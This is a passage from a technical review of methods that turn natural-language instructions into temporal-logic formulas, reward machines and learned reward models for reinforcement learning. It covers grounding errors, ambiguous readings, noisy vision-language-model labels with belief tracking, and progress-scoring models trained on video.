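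| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' classifier | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Formula shapes absent from the training data | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 52.2 |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 83.6 |

The large models used prompts with rules and examples, and each ran once. For a robot with a known set of commands, translation already works well. Nested formulas remain hard even for the best models. Schön and colleagues' classifier scored 44.1% on the second test set when they trained it only on Bayat and colleagues' training sentences, without the extra ones they had generated. In the run they examined, 96% of the errors had the wrong arrangement of operators.

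Errors can also follow a pattern. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several language models repeatedly swapped the "if" and "then" parts of one requirement. They also often translated only half of another requirement, which said that only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen.

### The wrong proposition

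VLTL-Bench, the benchmark from the study of verifiable translation, scores each step separately. NL2TL translated 100% of correctly lifted sentences in all three of the benchmark's settings. This score is less impressive because the benchmark has only 43 sentence and formula templates. In Bayat and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 got 76% of those formulas right without fine-tuning.

Grounding was much harder. In the warehouse setting, the system had to match "long chair" to the proposition for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to the one for a wine glass. The best of three small GPT models grounded every phrase correctly in only 13% of sentences, even when given a full list of objects and actions. Current models would probably do better.

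English and colleagues report that complete translation with NL2TL succeeded in 46 to 60% of cases. These figures are almost identical to their results for a more lenient test, in which a formula only had to accept one good example trajectory and reject one bad one. In the warehouse, the reported 46% success rate is also far above the 13% of sentences that were grounded entirely correctly, so many of the formulas probably passed despite a wrong proposition.

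Bayat and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a robot could visit. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 67.7% with placeholders. The researchers had also removed formulas that were impossible in that environment, so grounding may not explain the whole difference.

New domains can cause errors in both logic and grounding. The next table shows GraFT's accuracy on three datasets when it was trained on all three and when one was left out of training. Cleanup World comes from MacGlashan and colleagues' 2015 work, and GLTL comes from Gopalan and colleagues. Navi has more varied wording.

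| Training data | Cleanup World | GLTL | Navi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Without Cleanup World | 63.2% | 48.3% | 73.0% |
| Without GLTL | 58.8% | 41.1% | 73.1% |
| Without Navi | 70.0% | 56.2% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on Navi fell to 21% when the model trained without it. But accuracy also fell on datasets that remained in the training data, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the whole loss. Accuracy on GLTL, for example, never exceeded 56% in these tests, even when the model had trained on it.

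### What "and", "before" and "until" leave open

A translator can also choose the wrong temporal relation because the sentence allows several. "Then" has at least the three readings described earlier, and other common words are just as ambiguous. In the table, W means "weak until". The formula p W q is like p U q, but it also holds if q never happens and p stays true forever. The propositions are k for taking the key, d for opening the door, c for being in the corridor and g for a green light.

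| Instruction | Looser reading | Stricter reading | Accepted only by the looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key and open the door | F k ∧ F d | F(k ∧ F d) | The agent opens an unlocked door, then takes the key |
| Take the key before opening the door | ¬d W k | (¬d U k) ∧ F d | The agent does nothing |
| Stay out of the corridor until the light is green | ¬c W g | ¬c U g | The light never turns green, and the agent stays out |
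| Reach B or reach C while avoiding A | Avoid A only on the way to C | Avoid A in either case | The agent passes through A and reaches B |

The choice affects what the agent learns. The looser reading of "before" lets it succeed by standing still, and the stricter reading of "until" can make it fail because of a light it does not control. Experts differ on this too. Schön and colleagues use U for "avoid until", while one of the standard pattern collections they draw on uses W.

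GraFT gives F(red_room ∧ F green_room) as the translation of "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room". The formula treats "and" as "and then", which is sensible here, but its symbols do not show whether the robot or the box has to reach the green room.

The last row of the table comes from Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues' *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Their parser keeps several grammatical analyses of a sentence and turns each into a formula. They propose showing users the candidate formulas together with the trajectories a robot would follow under each.

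### Asking the user and checking examples

Showing users only the formula is unlikely to help much. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, found that most errors arose in turning English into LTL. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate the formula back into English with fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. They have not yet measured how many mistakes this catches.

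*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) clarifies requirements with the user before translating them into signal temporal logic, a temporal logic that includes numerical measurements and time limits. One model checks for missing details, such as the exact time meant by "soon", and another checks for wording with several meanings. Each time they find a problem, the system asks the user about it and rewrites the requirement. This improved formula accuracy by 12 to 14% on two benchmarks, and human evaluators judged that it had clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

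A clear requirement can still lead to a wrong formula, as Fang and colleagues' own worked example shows. After two questions, the requirement is that signal x₂ must decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The system translates this as

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The second half covers the first 30 seconds of the whole recording, whenever x₁ exceeds 0.2. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to decrease by 0.5.

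Example trajectories can reveal such mistakes only if they distinguish the possible readings. Suppose the good example for "take the key and open the door" shows the agent doing both in that order, and the bad example shows it doing neither. Both formulas in the first row of the table fit these examples. An example in which the agent opens the door first would distinguish them.

A program can search for situations in which different readings of a sentence give different results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that formalised each of 64 requirements for haemodialysis five times and used a solver to find concrete states on which the versions disagreed. It flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous, and none after clarification. Agreement between the five versions shows that the translation is consistent, but the writer may still have meant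 something else.

### How ARM-FM writes a reward machine

ARM-FM, a system by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, has a language model write the reward machine directly, without an intermediate formula. The model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment. It produces the machine, along with a Python function for each event and a short description of each machine state. An embedding model turns the state descriptions into vectors for the policy.

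One model drafts the reward machine and a second acts as critic. The critic is prompted to check whether the machine has as few states as possible, enforces the steps the task needs, handles setbacks such as losing a key, and avoids rewards that an agent could exploit. The critic must end with a list of changes or a statement that none are needed. The first model then revises its draft. A similar pair of prompts is used to write and check the Python code. A person can take over as critic in any round.

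For DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent needs a key to reach a green square behind a locked door, the result was:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | The agent holds a key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | The door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | The agent no longer holds the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | The agent is on the goal square | u₃ | 1.0 |

The Python function for the first event checks the simulator's records for what the agent is carrying and returns true if it is a key. Other functions search the whole grid, including parts the agent may not see, for an open door. ARM-FM therefore needs access to the environment's internal state and a description of the variables that hold it. Parac and colleagues say their own method, which uses images, is meant to remove this dependence.

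The agent receives the machine's rewards on top of the environment's own. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine earns a positive total and the final reward outweighs all the others. The argument fails when rewards are discounted. Suppose one route reaches the key at step 5 and the goal at step 101, another reaches the key at step 50 and the goal at step 100, and both open the door at the same step. The second route is better under the environment's reward alone. With γ = 0.99, however, the first earns about 0.07 more for the key and loses less than 0.01 at the goal, so the agent learns to prefer the first. The distortion is small, but the potential-based rewards described earlier avoid it.

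### How well the generated machines worked

Creus Castanyer and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate all the reward machines except those for XLand-MiniGrid, for which they used open models. They averaged their results over three random seeds.

On DoorKey, agents with the reward machine did better than DQN (a standard learning algorithm), DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. This held at every grid size, whether the layout was fixed or changed each episode. On three harder MiniGrid tasks with more doors, keys or obstacles, only the agent with the reward machine learned anything, and it came close to the maximum reward. A CLIP similarity reward made no progress on the MiniGrid tasks where it was tested.

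In Craftium, a three-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. PPO with the reward machine consistently completed the sequence, while plain PPO made almost no progress. On most of five Meta-World tasks, the robot arm succeeded more often with the machine than with only a sparse reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not compare the machine with a hand-written dense reward on these tasks.

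In DoorKey and the diamond task, the environment enforces the order of the important steps, because opening the door requires the key and getting the diamond requires the earlier materials. The environment's own reward also defined success. These experiments show that generated reward machines can make sparse-reward tasks learnable, but they provide little evidence about instructions whose order only the machine would enforce.

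XLand-MiniGrid creates large numbers of grid-world tasks with different rules and goals. The researchers tested the reward machine's rewards and the text embeddings separately and found that an agent learning ten tasks needed both. They also trained an agent on two tasks, then gave it a reward machine for a third that combined familiar subgoals, such as picking up a blue key. The agent solved the new task without further training. This shows that reuse is possible, but does not give a success rate across many new tasks.

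In one comparison, models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families wrote reward machines, code and descriptions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models were correct much more often, with Qwen3-32B among the best. Mistral-Small was better at the structure of the machine than at the code. Another Qwen model judged the answers, so the scores depend on its ability to spot mistakes and may favour Qwen models.

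People had to correct several of the reward machines used for training. One lacked a transition for dropping the key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, with the first reward values, the arm learned to grasp an object and then not move it to its destination. A person changed the values but not the events, since a reward machine can describe a task correctly and still reward the wrong behavior.

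The published machines also contain mistakes that the paper does not mention. In the diamond machine, all four reward lines refer to the move from the first state to the second. As written, it would reward the agent only for the wood. The agent's success suggests that the program used in training was different. In a task with two locked doors, the function for entering the goal room only checks whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns, which would be wrong in a different layout.

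### Learning costs directly from text

For prohibitions, some researchers skip formal logic and train a network to predict a cost from the text. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping its total cost below a limit.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained a network to read a constraint and predict which nearby places are forbidden and how many violations are allowed. The policy receives these predictions as input. Some constraints depended on earlier events, such as a ban on one kind of terrain after the agent has crossed another. Training the network required examples with known violations.

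In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed TTCT, a translator that learns to match whole trajectories with descriptions of constraints, much as CLIP matches images with captions. A second component estimates how much each step contributed to a violation, so the agent does not have to wait until the end of the episode for a cost. Dong and colleagues report fewer violations than with a standard hand-written cost function.

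A learned cost that matches text to trajectories needs no formula or list of propositions, so it can handle wording that nobody prepared for. However, it can only be tested on examples, whereas a program can prove that two formulas are equivalent or find a trajectory on which they differ. Matching text to trajectories may also bring back the problems of similarity scores, such as ignoring the order of two events.

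The more dangerous error also changes. With rewards for completed steps, Huang and colleagues worried most about false positives. With costs, missed violations are more dangerous because they teach the agent that it can take a forbidden action without penalty, whereas false alarms make it too cautious.

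## How does the agent know that a step is done?

Even a reward machine that matches the instruction exactly depends on its labelling function to detect whether the agent has taken the key or opened the door. If the function works from camera images, it will make some mistakes, and the agent will then be rewarded for steps it hasn't done or get no reward for steps it has.

### How small errors add up

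Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task does not have the key, and at every step there is a 2% chance that the labelling function wrongly reports that the agent has just taken it. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false report within 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single false report moves the machine permanently from u₀ to u₁. If the door is unlocked, the agent can then earn the full reward without the key. If the door is locked, the policy receives u₁ as input and the agent heads for a door that it cannot open.

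False reports of an open door or a touched skull also change this machine's state. If each of the three propositions has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the machine has a 99.8% chance of wrongly leaving u₀ within 100 steps.

Missing an event does less harm if the proposition stays true. An open door is still open on the next time step, so the labelling function can detect it then. But picking up a box happens on a single time step, and if the labelling function misses it, the machine may stay in the same state for the rest of the episode.

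The 87% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent, and errors in images often are not. If a shadow makes a closed drawer look open, it probably does so in every frame from that angle. In the extreme case, the labelling function mislabels every frame in 2% of episodes and none in the rest. The error rate per step is still 2%, but only 2% of episodes go wrong. But such errors are harder to correct, because checking the same scene again produces the same mistake.

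### Code, labelled recordings and vision-language models

ARM-FM (Creus Castanyer et al.) avoids most perception errors by computing the labels from the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera does not have.

Another option is to label recorded trajectories and train a classifier on them. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* and then treated the classifier's output as correct. Given any reward machine over the same propositions, an agent could compute its own rewards and learn the task without outside feedback. Their two environments were GeoGrid, a small grid with circles and triangles in three colours, and DrawerWorld, which has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes.

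The main advantage of a classifier for single propositions is that it can be reused in tasks that the recordings never show. No DrawerWorld recording involved more than one box, yet the agents learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task. In DrawerWorld, agents trained with this network earned high rewards according to its predictions but almost none according to the true labels.

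Li and colleagues also learned progress estimates, one for each proposition and one for its negation, and combined them into a potential for reward shaping. For "red and triangle" they took the lower of the two estimates, and for "red or triangle" the higher, so five propositions need only ten estimates. Without this shaping, the agents learned none of the DrawerWorld tasks. A potential based only on the machine's state did not help on these tasks, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box.

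Taking the lower estimate can mislead the agent. If the agent stands between a red circle and a green triangle, it is close to both a red object and a triangle, so the potential is high even if the only red triangle is on the other side of the grid.

In both environments, Li and colleagues produced the labels with a hand-written program, and they mention human annotation only as an alternative. Their results therefore show how well a classifier works with clean labels, but not with labels that contain human mistakes.

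A pretrained vision-language model (VLM) can answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" without simulator records or labelled recordings. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o in a simple driving game. Its labels were almost as useful for tracking the reward machine's state as those of a classifier trained on true labels from the game. But even that classifier made errors, so the agent needs a way to handle uncertain labels.

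### A belief instead of a yes or no

Suppose there is a prior probability of 0.1 that the agent has just taken the key. The labelling function reports the key in 90% of the cases where the agent has taken it (the true-positive rate) and in 5% of the cases where it has not (the false-positive rate). After a positive report, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

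Naive tracking treats every label as correct, so it would assign probability 1 to u₁. A belief over machine states keeps the uncertainty, assigning 0.67 to u₁ and 0.33 to u₀.

The rarer an event is, the larger the share of its detections that are false alarms. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. If a sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with a coffee machine and in cells without one, a report of coffee has only a 0.65 probability of being correct.

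The paper extends Prob-IRM, a method that Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. Prob-IRM starts without an instruction and learns the reward machine from the agent's episodes. It samples several plausible error-free versions of each noisy episode. A logic-learning program then searches for a simple machine that accepts most of the successes and rejects most of the failures. If the machine's beliefs at the end of episodes differ too much from the outcomes, the program learns a new machine.

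The reward also depends on the agent's beliefs. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the agent receives the increase in its belief that it has succeeded minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. The method assumes that the agent is uncertain only about the intermediate steps, and that it knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person is watching.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on office errands, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, and on a task with moving coloured balls. It usually did about as well as the same agent with a correct hand-written machine. An earlier method that treated the labels as correct did well on the office errands without noise, but much worse with it. In the noisiest setting, Prob-IRM worked on sequences of up to three locations, became less reliable at four and did very badly at five. It needs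 some error-free successes to learn from, and these become rarer as the task gets longer.

"80% confidence" means that 80% of the sensor's positive reports are correct. With coffee in only two of 108 cells, this requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5% of steps, so the noise is milder than the 80% figure may suggest.

### When the same mistake counts twice

Prob-IRM updates its belief as if each label were independent evidence. Li and colleagues (2024) call this independent belief updating and show how it can go wrong. In their example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite. It gives one cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig there, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. A second dig in the same cell raises that belief to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and ten digs raise it to 0.97. The true probability is still 0.3, because the cell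 either contains gold or does not.

With independent updating, the trained mining robot kept digging in one cell. In another task, an agent had to clean a kitchen and leave the house, but it often stayed in the foyer. It could not see the kitchen from there, and at each step the update added a small probability that someone had already done the chores. With naive tracking, the agent in the driving game learned to reverse through red lights. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the traffic light while reversing.

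Li and colleagues' best method trains a network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the whole history of observations. The network can learn that ten digs in one cell count as a single piece of evidence. An agent using this method performed about as well as one with perfect labels in all four environments, while agents that ignored the reward machine made little progress. However, each new machine needs its own training data, labelled with the true machine states.

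The agents in these experiments also received the true rewards during training and had to act without true labels only afterwards. A wrong belief could lead the agent to choose bad actions, but it could not change which behavior was rewarded. When the reward is computed from labels that may be wrong, the same mistake can train the agent to do a different task.

A similar build-up affected Prob-IRM. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, the agent with the correct hand-written machine did worse than the agent with a learned one. At each step, the sensors had a small chance of falsely reporting both coffee and the office. These chances added up until the belief in success was high enough to end the episode too early. With the learned machine, this belief grew more slowly.

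### How RM-VLM uses a vision-language model

In RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues compute the reward from a VLM's labels and use a belief to limit the damage from wrong ones. The system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes a shared list of propositions.
2. It writes a reward machine for each task. If parts of a task are independent, it writes a small machine for each part, and a program combines them.
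3. A VLM examines recorded episodes and labels one proposition at a time. For GeoGrid and the robot tasks, each query also includes one image where the proposition is true and one where it is false.
4. The system calculates a belief over the machine's states and a reward from these labels. The policy receives the image and the belief as input.

The researchers used Gemma-4-31B, an open model, for both the writing and the labelling. Querying it at every step of live training would be too slow, so they trained a small image classifier on its labels.

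The belief update goes through every pair of a previous machine state u and a set of propositions L that could be true. For each pair, it multiplies the previous belief in u, the probability of L in that state, and the probability that the VLM would give the observed labels if L were true. It adds the product to the new belief in the state that the machine enters from u when L is true. Finally, it scales the new beliefs so that they sum to 1.

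This differs from independent updating because the probability of L depends on the machine's state, so later labels can undo an earlier mistake. Suppose the key stays visible in the agent's hand once it has been taken, and the agent cannot drop it. After the first positive report, the belief in u₁ is 0.67. If the next report is negative, there are three possibilities:

- The agent already had the key, and the VLM missed it: 0.667 × 0.1 = 0.067.
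- The agent has only just taken it, and the VLM missed it: 0.333 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003.
- The agent does not have it: 0.333 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.285.

The belief in u₁ falls to (0.067 + 0.003)/0.355, or about 0.20. The table compares this with the other two methods, for a machine with no way back from u₁.

| Belief that the agent has the key | One positive report | Positive, then negative | Two positive reports |
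|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tracking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent updating | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| RM-VLM | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The last column shows a remaining weakness in RM-VLM's update, which also assumes that the VLM's errors are independent from one step to the next. If the VLM misread the same view twice, the second report would add no evidence, and the belief should stay near 0.67.

The update can also use facts about the environment. In GeoGrid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so if the VLM reports "red" without a shape, the report is probably wrong. Parac, Ardon and colleagues give an example in which the task is to reach a red object. After a report of "red" alone, the belief that the agent has not reached one is 0.94. If the VLM reports "red" and "circle" together, the belief that the agent has reached one rises to 0.84.

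### A reward that can be taken back

RM-VLM's reward is the change in the reward that the agent can expect to have earned so far. Let bₜ(u) be the belief in machine state u at step t. Let αₜ(u) be the expected total of the machine's rewards up to that step if u is the true state. Then

rₜ = Σ bₜ(u)αₜ(u) − Σ bₜ₋₁(u)αₜ₋₁(u),

where both sums run over all machine states. The α values are necessary for machines with loops, because an agent can be in the same state after one completed round or after five.

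Suppose taking the key gives a reward of 0.1. After the first positive report, the agent receives 0.067. If the next report is negative, the expected total falls to 0.020, so the agent receives −0.047. This cancels most of the mistaken reward, whereas naive tracking would have given the full 0.1 and not taken it back. When the belief is certain at every step, the formula gives the machine's ordinary reward.

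Discounting weakens a correction that comes late, so an agent can still gain a little from a temporary mistake.

RM-VLM adds a potential-based reward for progress through the machine. One version also rewards progress towards the next transition, using Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a VLM estimates progress from shuffled frames.

### Results on twelve tasks

Parac, Ardon and colleagues generated machines ten times for each of twelve tasks, and 114 of the 120 machines accepted the same sequences as an expert's version. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once. All 120 were correct when the language model received the expert's propositions. Only 87 were correct when it had to write each task as a single machine, and it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps could come in several orders.

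These prompts described each scene and its physical rules, and some gave advice on designing the machine, such as adding failure transitions when a task specifies a strict order. The high success rate therefore applies to environments that a person has already described carefully.

The researchers trained the policies with expert-written propositions, machines and prior probabilities instead of the generated machines. They therefore tested the translation and the learning separately, and never ran the whole process from a sentence to a trained policy.

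The tasks came from three environments. GeoGrid was the grid from Ground-Compose-Reinforce. OGBench-Scene had a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent moved through a three-dimensional room in first-person view and picked up boxes and balls.

In the main experiments, the agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings. The three baselines were behaviour cloning, which imitated the recorded actions; GVL, which rewarded estimated progress on the whole task; and VLM success detection, which asked the model when the whole task was complete. The table gives success rates for the best baseline on each task, for RM-VLM without GVL, and for the same method with naive tracking or true labels. For the repeated GeoGrid sequence, it instead gives the number of completed rounds relative to the agent with true labels.

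| Task | Best baseline | Naive tracking | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: red, green, then blue triangle | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: repeat that sequence | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, in colour order | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: three colours in order, no triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
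| Robot: close both, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, window open | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: red, green, then blue box | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: all six objects, in colour order | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
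| MiniWorld: ball, box, then ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM beat the baselines on every task, but most of the advantage came from the reward machine rather than the belief. Naive tracking did just as well in GeoGrid and MiniWorld, where the labels were accurate. Even with true labels, agents scored only 0.58 on the MiniWorld task that forbids boxes, so something other than labelling limited them.

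The belief clearly helped on three of the robot tasks. Part of that gain may come from the machines, because the version with the full belief had extra states for unlocking the drawer and window that the naive version lacked.

Labelling was much harder in the robot scenes. The VLM was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59% of frames. The window was not fully open in 64% of them, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. Training the small classifier on the VLM's labels removed almost all the errors in GeoGrid but did not help with the window. This suggests that the GeoGrid errors were scattered, while the window errors followed a pattern that the classifier learned.

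The agents still learned to open the window, probably because it has to be unlocked first. The VLM recognised the locks at least 97% of the time, so the belief could rule out an open window while the lock was still on. The locks don't help when the task is to close the drawer and window, since the robot can engage them whether these are open or closed. This may explain why RM-VLM reached only 0.53 on closing and locking, compared with 0.97 for true labels.

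The choice of offline learning algorithm contributed to that low score, as well as the wrong labels. A different algorithm reached a success rate of 0.92 with the same rewards, but it did worse on both cube tasks.

The dense GVL term sometimes sped up early learning but did not improve the final results. Average success was higher with the term on only one of the twelve tasks, closing and locking (0.58 versus 0.53), and single runs varied by much more than that difference.

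In GeoGrid, agents trained through live interaction did as well with rewards from VLM labels as with rewards from Ground-Compose-Reinforce, whose classifier had learned from true labels. The VLM's labels were 99.6% accurate in GeoGrid but only 85.7% in the robot scenes, so the result may not hold there.

### Adding errors on purpose

GeoGrid's labels were nearly perfect, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues added errors to two of its tasks by flipping each true label with a fixed probability, both in the recordings and during testing. The table gives success rates.

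| Labels flipped | Colour order: naive | Colour order: independent | Colour order: RM-VLM | No triangles: naive | No triangles: independent | No triangles: RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At a 2% error rate, naive tracking reached a wrong machine state in 46% of the colour-order episodes. Independent updating failed completely on that task because small probabilities spread the belief over too many states. RM-VLM was the most robust on both tasks, but its success on the colour-order task still fell by about a fifth.

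These errors were independent, as RM-VLM's update assumes, so the test conditions favoured the method. If a VLM repeatedly misread the same view, its errors would be harder to correct.

RM-VLM also requires the VLM's error rate on each proposition. The researchers estimated these rates by comparing the VLM's answers with true labels on some of the recordings. Using the method on a real robot would therefore still require labeling some examples. The estimates can be fairly rough when errors are rare. At a true rate of 2%, assuming half or twice that rate made little difference. But at a true rate of 5%, assuming a rate of 10% reduced success from 0.52 to zero because the belief became too vague to learn from.

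### A triangle, then a circle

A final experiment tested why a VLM does better with a reward machine than when it judges the whole task. Parac, Ardon and colleagues recorded 200 episodes in which an agent took the best route to a triangle and then to a circle. They asked the VLM for progress scores and measured how well the scores matched the true order of the frames, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

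| What the VLM had to judge | Order correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole task, from ordinary images | 0.54 |
| The whole task, with visited objects coloured yellow | 0.88 |
| Each step separately, after splitting the episode at the triangle | 0.99 |

In the ordinary images, an agent on an empty cell looks the same before and after it has visited the triangle. GVL shuffles the frames, so the VLM cannot use their order to tell whether the visit has happened. Colouring visited objects adds this information to the image, much like the extra bit in the three-cell example. Splitting the episode provides it from outside the image, as a reward machine does.

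Some of the improvement from splitting is automatic, and the rest comes from the VLM's estimates. If the two parts are equally long and every frame in the second part scores higher than every frame in the first, the average correlation is 0.75 even when the scores within each part are random.

Splitting a goal into simpler questions made almost no difference by itself. For "reach a red object or a triangle", which needs no memory, asking about the whole goal gave a correlation of 0.93, and asking about each half separately gave 0.94.

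## Do reward models trained on video respect state and order?

RM-VLM needs a list of propositions and a reward machine for every task. Another approach is to train one model on large collections of robot video. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs a progress score for each moment. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that hand-designed rewards take more work with every task a general-purpose robot attempts. A shared model can score a new task as soon as someone types the instruction.

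No part of a reward model trained on video has to represent the order of steps. The model can learn order only from its training videos, most of which show tasks done correctly from start to finish.

### Progress as a position in the video

A successful demonstration is easy to label with progress scores. If it has T frames and the robot works steadily, frame t is roughly t/T of the way through the task. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gets progress scores from a general-purpose VLM without further training. They gave 30 frames and a task description to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a completion percentage for each frame.

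When the frames were in their original order, the model tended to return steadily rising scores for every video, however well the robot performed. Ma, Hejna and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames so that the model had to judge each one by its content. They left the first frame in place as a reference because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

Shuffling the frames hides how much time has passed, but it also removes the information about earlier events that the VLM needed in the triangle-and-circle experiment. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with single frames. In its six-frame example, the second and fifth frames look identical because the hand passes the same spot on its way to a drawer and on its way back. A model that estimates the remaining steps from one frame can only learn the average for the two visits.

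| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (looks like 2) | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steps remaining | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate from one frame | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

A reward for reducing the estimate would penalise two correct moves, from frame 2 to 3 and from frame 4 to 5. Liu, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of recent frames. This works if the window is long enough to include something that differs between the two visits.

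Their own system takes two single frames and predicts how far apart in time they are, giving a negative number if the second frame came first. It learned from 100 videos per task. With its rewards and a sparse success signal, simulated robot arms solved nine of ten Meta-World tasks almost perfectly within 200,000 interactions. Stages that look identical are therefore not a problem in every task.

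### Teaching a model that progress can be lost

Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates them by playing part of a video forwards and then backwards. The model learns to predict falling progress during the reversed part. ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame, so the model cannot infer progress from a frame's place in the sequence. The method starts from a small set of demonstrations and then fine-tunes a policy on new variations of the tasks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that it beat the baselines by a factor of two in simulation and made policies for real two-armed robots five times better.

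Liang, Lin and colleagues object that real setbacks happen forwards in time. A reversed video of a robot putting down a cup shows the gripper smoothly lifting it, which looks quite different from a cup slipping out of the gripper.

Long tasks are also difficult because one score has to cover many different steps. *SARM* (2025) first estimates the stage of the task and then the progress within that stage. An earlier method, DrS, also used stages, but it took them from the simulator and trained a separate classifier for each. Another earlier method, REDS, produced a reward that rose in jumps, while SARM's score changes from frame to frame.

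SARM's stage estimate serves a similar purpose to the state of a reward machine, but a network infers the stage from images, so an error about the stage also makes the progress score wrong. People also have to label the stages for each task. *SARM2* (2026) reduces that work by sorting video segments into 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share. The class alone cannot identify a step when an instruction repeats an action, as in "Press the red button, then the blue one", where only the objects distinguish the two presses.

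### Three models from 2026

GVL works poorly with open VLMs. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the video but are bad at writing numbers. TOPReward therefore presents the video up to time t with a statement that the robot completes the instructed task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

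rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

A probability of 50% gives −0.69, and a probability of 1% gives −4.6. The method needs no training.

Robometer does need training, and its main innovation is a way to use failed attempts. Nobody can easily say how complete a failed attempt is at each moment, but it is easy to say that a successful one is better. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM with four billion parameters on progress labels from demonstrations and on comparisons between two videos. They built the comparisons in three ways:

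- They paired a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction.
- They paired videos of two different tasks and kept only one of the instructions. The video of the other task received a progress label of zero throughout.
- They paired a demonstration with a rewound version of itself.

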